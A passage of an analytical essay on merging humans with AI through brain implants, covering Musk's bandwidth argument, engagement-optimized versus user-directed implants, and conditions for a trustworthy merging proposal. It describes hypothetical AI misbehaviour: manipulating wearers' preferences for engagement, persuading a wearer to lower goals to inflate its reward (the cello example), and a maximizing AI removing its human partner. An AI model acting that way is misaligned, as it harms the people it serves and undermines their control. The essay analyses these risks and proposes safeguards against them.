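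Wearers might instead control the software themselves. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap*, an essay sympathetic to merging, calls for robust property rights in people's computing tools and stronger legal protection for data about their minds. Philosophers who think devices can literally be parts of a mind have another reason to want such protection. Autonomy's *The ethics of extension* takes up David Chalmers's example of a stolen smartphone. Most people would call this theft, but if the phone is part of its owner's mind, stealing it starts to look more like an assault. Cardiff University's *Mind my extended mind* (2023) suggests that whether devices are parts of us could greatly affect how companies design them and how the law protects them.

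Owning an implant the way people now own their phones wouldn't be enough, because phone owners have almost no say in what their feeds optimize for. Control over an implant would have to include the power to choose the AI it connects to, set that AI's goals and replace it.

The claim that people would change more is plausible if a device can stimulate reward circuitry. The way merging is supposed to feel also supports it. Musk told Urban that the tertiary layer could feel "like it's part of you", and Urban explains that a disagreement with the AI would then seem like an internal debate. Someone still scrolling at midnight can blame the app, but they couldn't if the suggestion to continue felt like their own idea.

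The larger fish can punish a cleaner wrasse for biting only because it feels the bite, and a successful merge would make it hard for people to notice when the AI was harming them. Urban warns that a hacker could change somebody's vote without the person knowing, but the company that runs the AI could do this without hacking anything. Giving up the AI would also be harder, since people who speak through an implant can't put it aside for a week to find out whether they are better off without it.

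A closer link could also give wearers more control. Hyperdimensional suggests that an AI with enough access to brain data might express people's desires better than they can. Such an AI would serve people well if it acted on those desires, but not if it sold access to them. The fourth premise is therefore plausible for a link that a company runs for its own ends, but it isn't true of brain links in general.

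### The cortex also trains the limbic system

An advocate of merging can accept that AI will shape human drives but deny that this is a problem. The cortex shapes them all the time, as when people calm themselves down, get over their fear of spiders or learn to like coffee. If the limbic system and the cortex normally shape each other, it seems unfair to object to AI doing the same as a third layer.

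The usual reply is that the limbic system and the cortex share one body. If someone's cortex overrode a sensible fear of heights and they fell to their death, both would die. The cortex also has only one limbic system, whereas a company can make up for losing some users by keeping others. Suppose a redesign ruins the sleep of 1,000 subscribers, who cancel, but keeps 5,000 others who would have left. At $20 a month each, the company takes in $80,000 a month more than it would have without the redesign.

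Shared fate has a more exact meaning in biology. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) discusses cases in which separate entities became parts of a new individual, as when single cells formed bodies. The parts came to reproduce together, so natural selection acted on the whole. Today's AI systems don't fit this pattern, because they don't reproduce when companies retrain and update them, and people have children with or without them.

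That could change. Rainey imagines a society that gives each child an AI derived from the ones their parents used, so that people and AI would pass on their traits together. AI systems might also reproduce and evolve separately from people. Their interests could then diverge from ours, and a partnership would need policing, sanctions or choice of partner to keep the two sides aligned.

But a shared fate isn't enough to keep humans in charge. The cells of animals and plants descend from a partnership between two microbes. One gave rise to the nucleus, which regulates the cell, and the other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. The two share a fate, but the mitochondrion ended up subordinate. Rainey warns that humans could too, even though they created the AI.

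He also describes how this might begin in business, with a company storing its routines and knowledge in an AI that others copy into new firms, which then recruit new people. Competition would favor the combinations of people and AI that are copied most reliably, and firms would tend to train and keep employees who follow the AI's routines. Although the people and the AI would succeed or fail together, the people would still be the ones adapting.

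Addiction shows that even parts of the same brain, which share a fate, can work against each other. A shared fate also isn't always necessary for one party to serve another's interests. A good doctor who changes a patient's habits doesn't share the patient's illness, but professional duties, the patient's freedom to leave and the threat of a lawsuit give the doctor reasons to act in the patient's interest.

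So the reply refutes the claim that two-way shaping is harmless because the brain does it. niplav's *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment* similarly calls Musk's comparison "leaky", because the limbic system and the cortex aren't well described as optimizers of unequal intelligence with different goals. The reply shows that whoever runs the AI must also lose when the user loses, which the brain ensures automatically but a subscription doesn't. It doesn't show that an AI could never shape people safely.

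### Two identical implants

Imagine two implants with the same electrodes, decoder, connection speed and AI model. The company behind the first tunes the AI to increase minutes of use. The AI in the second works toward goals that the wearer sets and can revise.

One evening the wearer sits down to finish a job application. The AI can take either of two approaches. One would lead to 20 minutes of use and a 90% chance that the wearer finishes, and the other to 60 minutes and a 30% chance. Which approach has which effect depends on the wearer's mood, so the AI has to infer it from brain signals. Let a be the probability that it infers correctly. The first implant then picks the 60-minute approach with probability a, and the second picks the 20-minute approach with probability a. The chance of finishing is

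0.9 − 0.6a with the first implant, and 0.3 + 0.6a with the second.

| Probability of a correct inference | First implant: average minutes | First implant: chance of finishing | Second implant: average minutes | Second implant: chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (a coin toss) | 40 | 60% | 40 | 60% |
| 75% | 50 | 45% | 30 | 75% |
| 100% | 60 | 30% | 20 | 90% |

When the signal is useless, the two implants have the same effect. As the signal improves, the second implant makes its wearer more likely to finish the application, while the first makes its wearer less likely to finish it. Bandwidth increases the effect of whichever objective the AI already has but doesn't determine that objective.

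Musk gives bandwidth a much larger role. He told Urban that if the link is too slow, the AI will remain something "other" and be more likely to turn on people, whereas a fast link would make it part of them. The example supports him up to a point, because the second implant works only as well as its signal allows. But he also rightly asked how anyone could ensure that separate, far more intelligent AIs don't have "optimization functions" contrary to humanity's interests. A faster connection doesn't ensure this, since the first implant's connection is as fast as anyone could want and the implant is still optimized for minutes of use.

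niplav reaches a similar view by comparing an implant with a keyboard. Anything people could do through an implant to supervise an AI, such as rating its behavior or inspecting its workings, they can probably do by typing. The implant makes it faster. If the AI then becomes twice as fast or capable, a twofold gain in the speed of supervision disappears.

The same hardware could also change cravings in either direction. If both devices can stimulate the brain, the wearer of the second might use it to turn down a craving for sugar, as Naam imagined, while the first might turn the same craving up whenever that kept its wearer connected.

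Letting the wearer revise the goals creates a new problem, because the second AI can then gain by lowering the wearer's ambitions, much as the first implant gains from extending the evening. Suppose the AI earns a point for each goal achieved, and the wearer wants to learn the cello, which has a 30% chance of success. If the AI persuades the wearer to settle for listening to cello music, which has a 99% chance, its expected score rises from 0.30 to 0.99.

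One solution is to deduct the difference, 0.69, from the AI's reward for the new goal. The AI would then expect 0.30 whether or not the wearer changed the goal, so it would have no incentive to encourage or resist the change. This requires an honest estimate of the chances, and it wouldn't stop the AI from influencing the wearer by accident. But it does show that giving a wearer the power to revise goals takes more careful design than adding a "change goal" button.

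### A weak conclusion and a strong one

The argument can support two conclusions, and the evidence for them is very different. The weak conclusion is that merging can't secure human control until somebody has settled whose objective the AI serves. This follows from the revised first premise and the two implants, and would still follow if every study of feeds had found no effect.

niplav, who claims no expertise in neuroscience or AI alignment, arrives at nearly the same conclusion by assuming that the AI maximizes some goal of its own. If the human partner could interfere with that goal, the AI would have a reason to remove the human from the partnership. Merging would therefore help only if the AI were already aligned or were not a maximizer. The argument from company metrics needs a weaker assumption, since a company can select for minutes of use even if the AI has no goals of its own.

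The strong conclusion, that merging makes matters worse, depends on the third and fourth premises and on what we compare merging with. Advocates compare it with a future in which vastly more capable AI exists and people have no direct link to it, rather than with life today. Hyperdimensional argues that enhancing our brains is probably the only way to keep up with what AI will unleash, and that humans may lose their primacy if they don't try. When Urban questioned whether a brain interface would be enough, Musk admitted that it wouldn't solve every problem but called it "directionally correct".

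People without implants in that future would still face company-tuned AI through their phones. To establish the strong conclusion, a critic would have to show that a link increases the AI's influence over the wearer more than the wearer's influence over the AI. Nobody has measured either increase.

The answer seems clear for some designs. A device that stimulated reward circuitry, run by a company that earned money from hours of use, would almost certainly make things worse. An implant that only reads brain activity and lets a paralyzed person speak almost certainly gives the wearer more control than it takes away. The consumer devices that Musk and Altman have in mind fall somewhere between these, and for them the strong conclusion is a reasonable but unconfirmed fear.

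Merging may not let people keep up with AI for long. niplav points out that once an AI is better than people at most parts of a task, the human partner becomes the bottleneck, and AI systems working without people may outcompete the pair. If so, wearers would accept a lasting risk to their preferences for an advantage that might be temporary.

### Conditions for a merging proposal

The hardware doesn't determine whose objective the AI serves, so anyone who proposes merging with AI has to specify who sets that objective and how people could verify this. To pass the counterfactual test, the AI would have to act differently if its wearers' considered preferences changed. A company that earns money from minutes of use has no incentive to build such an AI.

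The proposal must also ensure that nobody profits from changing the wearer. This applies both to the AI's training, as in the cello example, and to the company's experiments, since retention tests can favor versions that change what wearers want.

Wearers need help detecting such changes because a suggestion may feel like their own thought. An independent auditor would have to know what the company trains and selects for, and measure wearers' preferences before and after they start using the device.

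Wearers should be able to change the AI without another operation and without losing the ability to speak or move a cursor. Hyperdimensional argues that people should also be able to opt out of merging altogether, but that market forces alone probably wouldn't make this possible. Merging could become what Brown's research calls a "cultural fitness trap", which ANU Reporter describes as a technology or behavior so rewarding and so embedded in society that individuals struggle to give it up even when it harms them. If employers came to expect implants, people might find it hard to refuse one even if they had a legal right to.

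The case for merging also requires that control over the AI extensions' objectives be widely distributed. Musk wants the extensions to be spread among billions of people. He told Urban that it would be fine if everyone came from Superman's home planet, but dangerous if only one person did. However, the number of implants doesn't measure how widely control over their objectives is shared. If three companies tuned a billion implants, Musk's "sum of human will" would depend heavily on those companies' metrics.

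All of this must keep working as the AI becomes more capable. A wearer who notices when today's AI steers them may not notice when a much more capable one does, so a safeguard that relies on the wearer's vigilance is likely to fail with very capable AI, which is when merging is supposed to matter most. For such AI, the proposal needs a solution to alignment that doesn't depend on the link.

### The best case for merging

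A merging proposal could meet most of these conditions. It might start with an implant that only reads brain activity and restores speech or movement, so the wearer gets a clear benefit and can tell whether it works. The wearer would choose an AI from competing suppliers and pay a fee that didn't depend on use. The AI would work toward the wearer's stated goals and ask the wearer what to do when those goals conflicted. Brain signals would help it notice misunderstandings, but it would not earn a reward just for producing a satisfied response.

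Neuralink's decoders already do a small part of this, since they turn intended movements into actual ones. niplav suggests some less familiar uses for a fast link. People with implants might be able to follow an AI's reasoning as it happens and stop a bad plan before the AI acts on it. They could also do the long-term planning, where misaligned goals may be most dangerous, and leave short-term tasks to the AI. If these ideas worked, higher bandwidth would improve safety somewhat. But people would still plan slowly, and a company that let the AI do the planning might well overtake one that didn't.

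The business case for giving up engagement as a target is harder to make, because a supplier that does so also gives up revenue, and its competitors might not follow. Rules that applied to all suppliers would help, as Brown and Brooks argue for phones. Some buyers might also pay more for an AI they could trust with access to their brains, much as people pay for a lawyer who works only for them.

The Nation (2026) quotes Altman as writing in May 2026 that OpenAI wants to build tools that "augment and elevate people". A company with that aim could show that it can meet these conditions with a phone assistant before offering a brain implant. It could let users set and revise the assistant's goals, let outsiders audit what the assistant optimizes for, and publish how users' preferences changed over a year. If the company couldn't meet them on a phone, which people can put down, there would be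 little reason to trust it with an implant.
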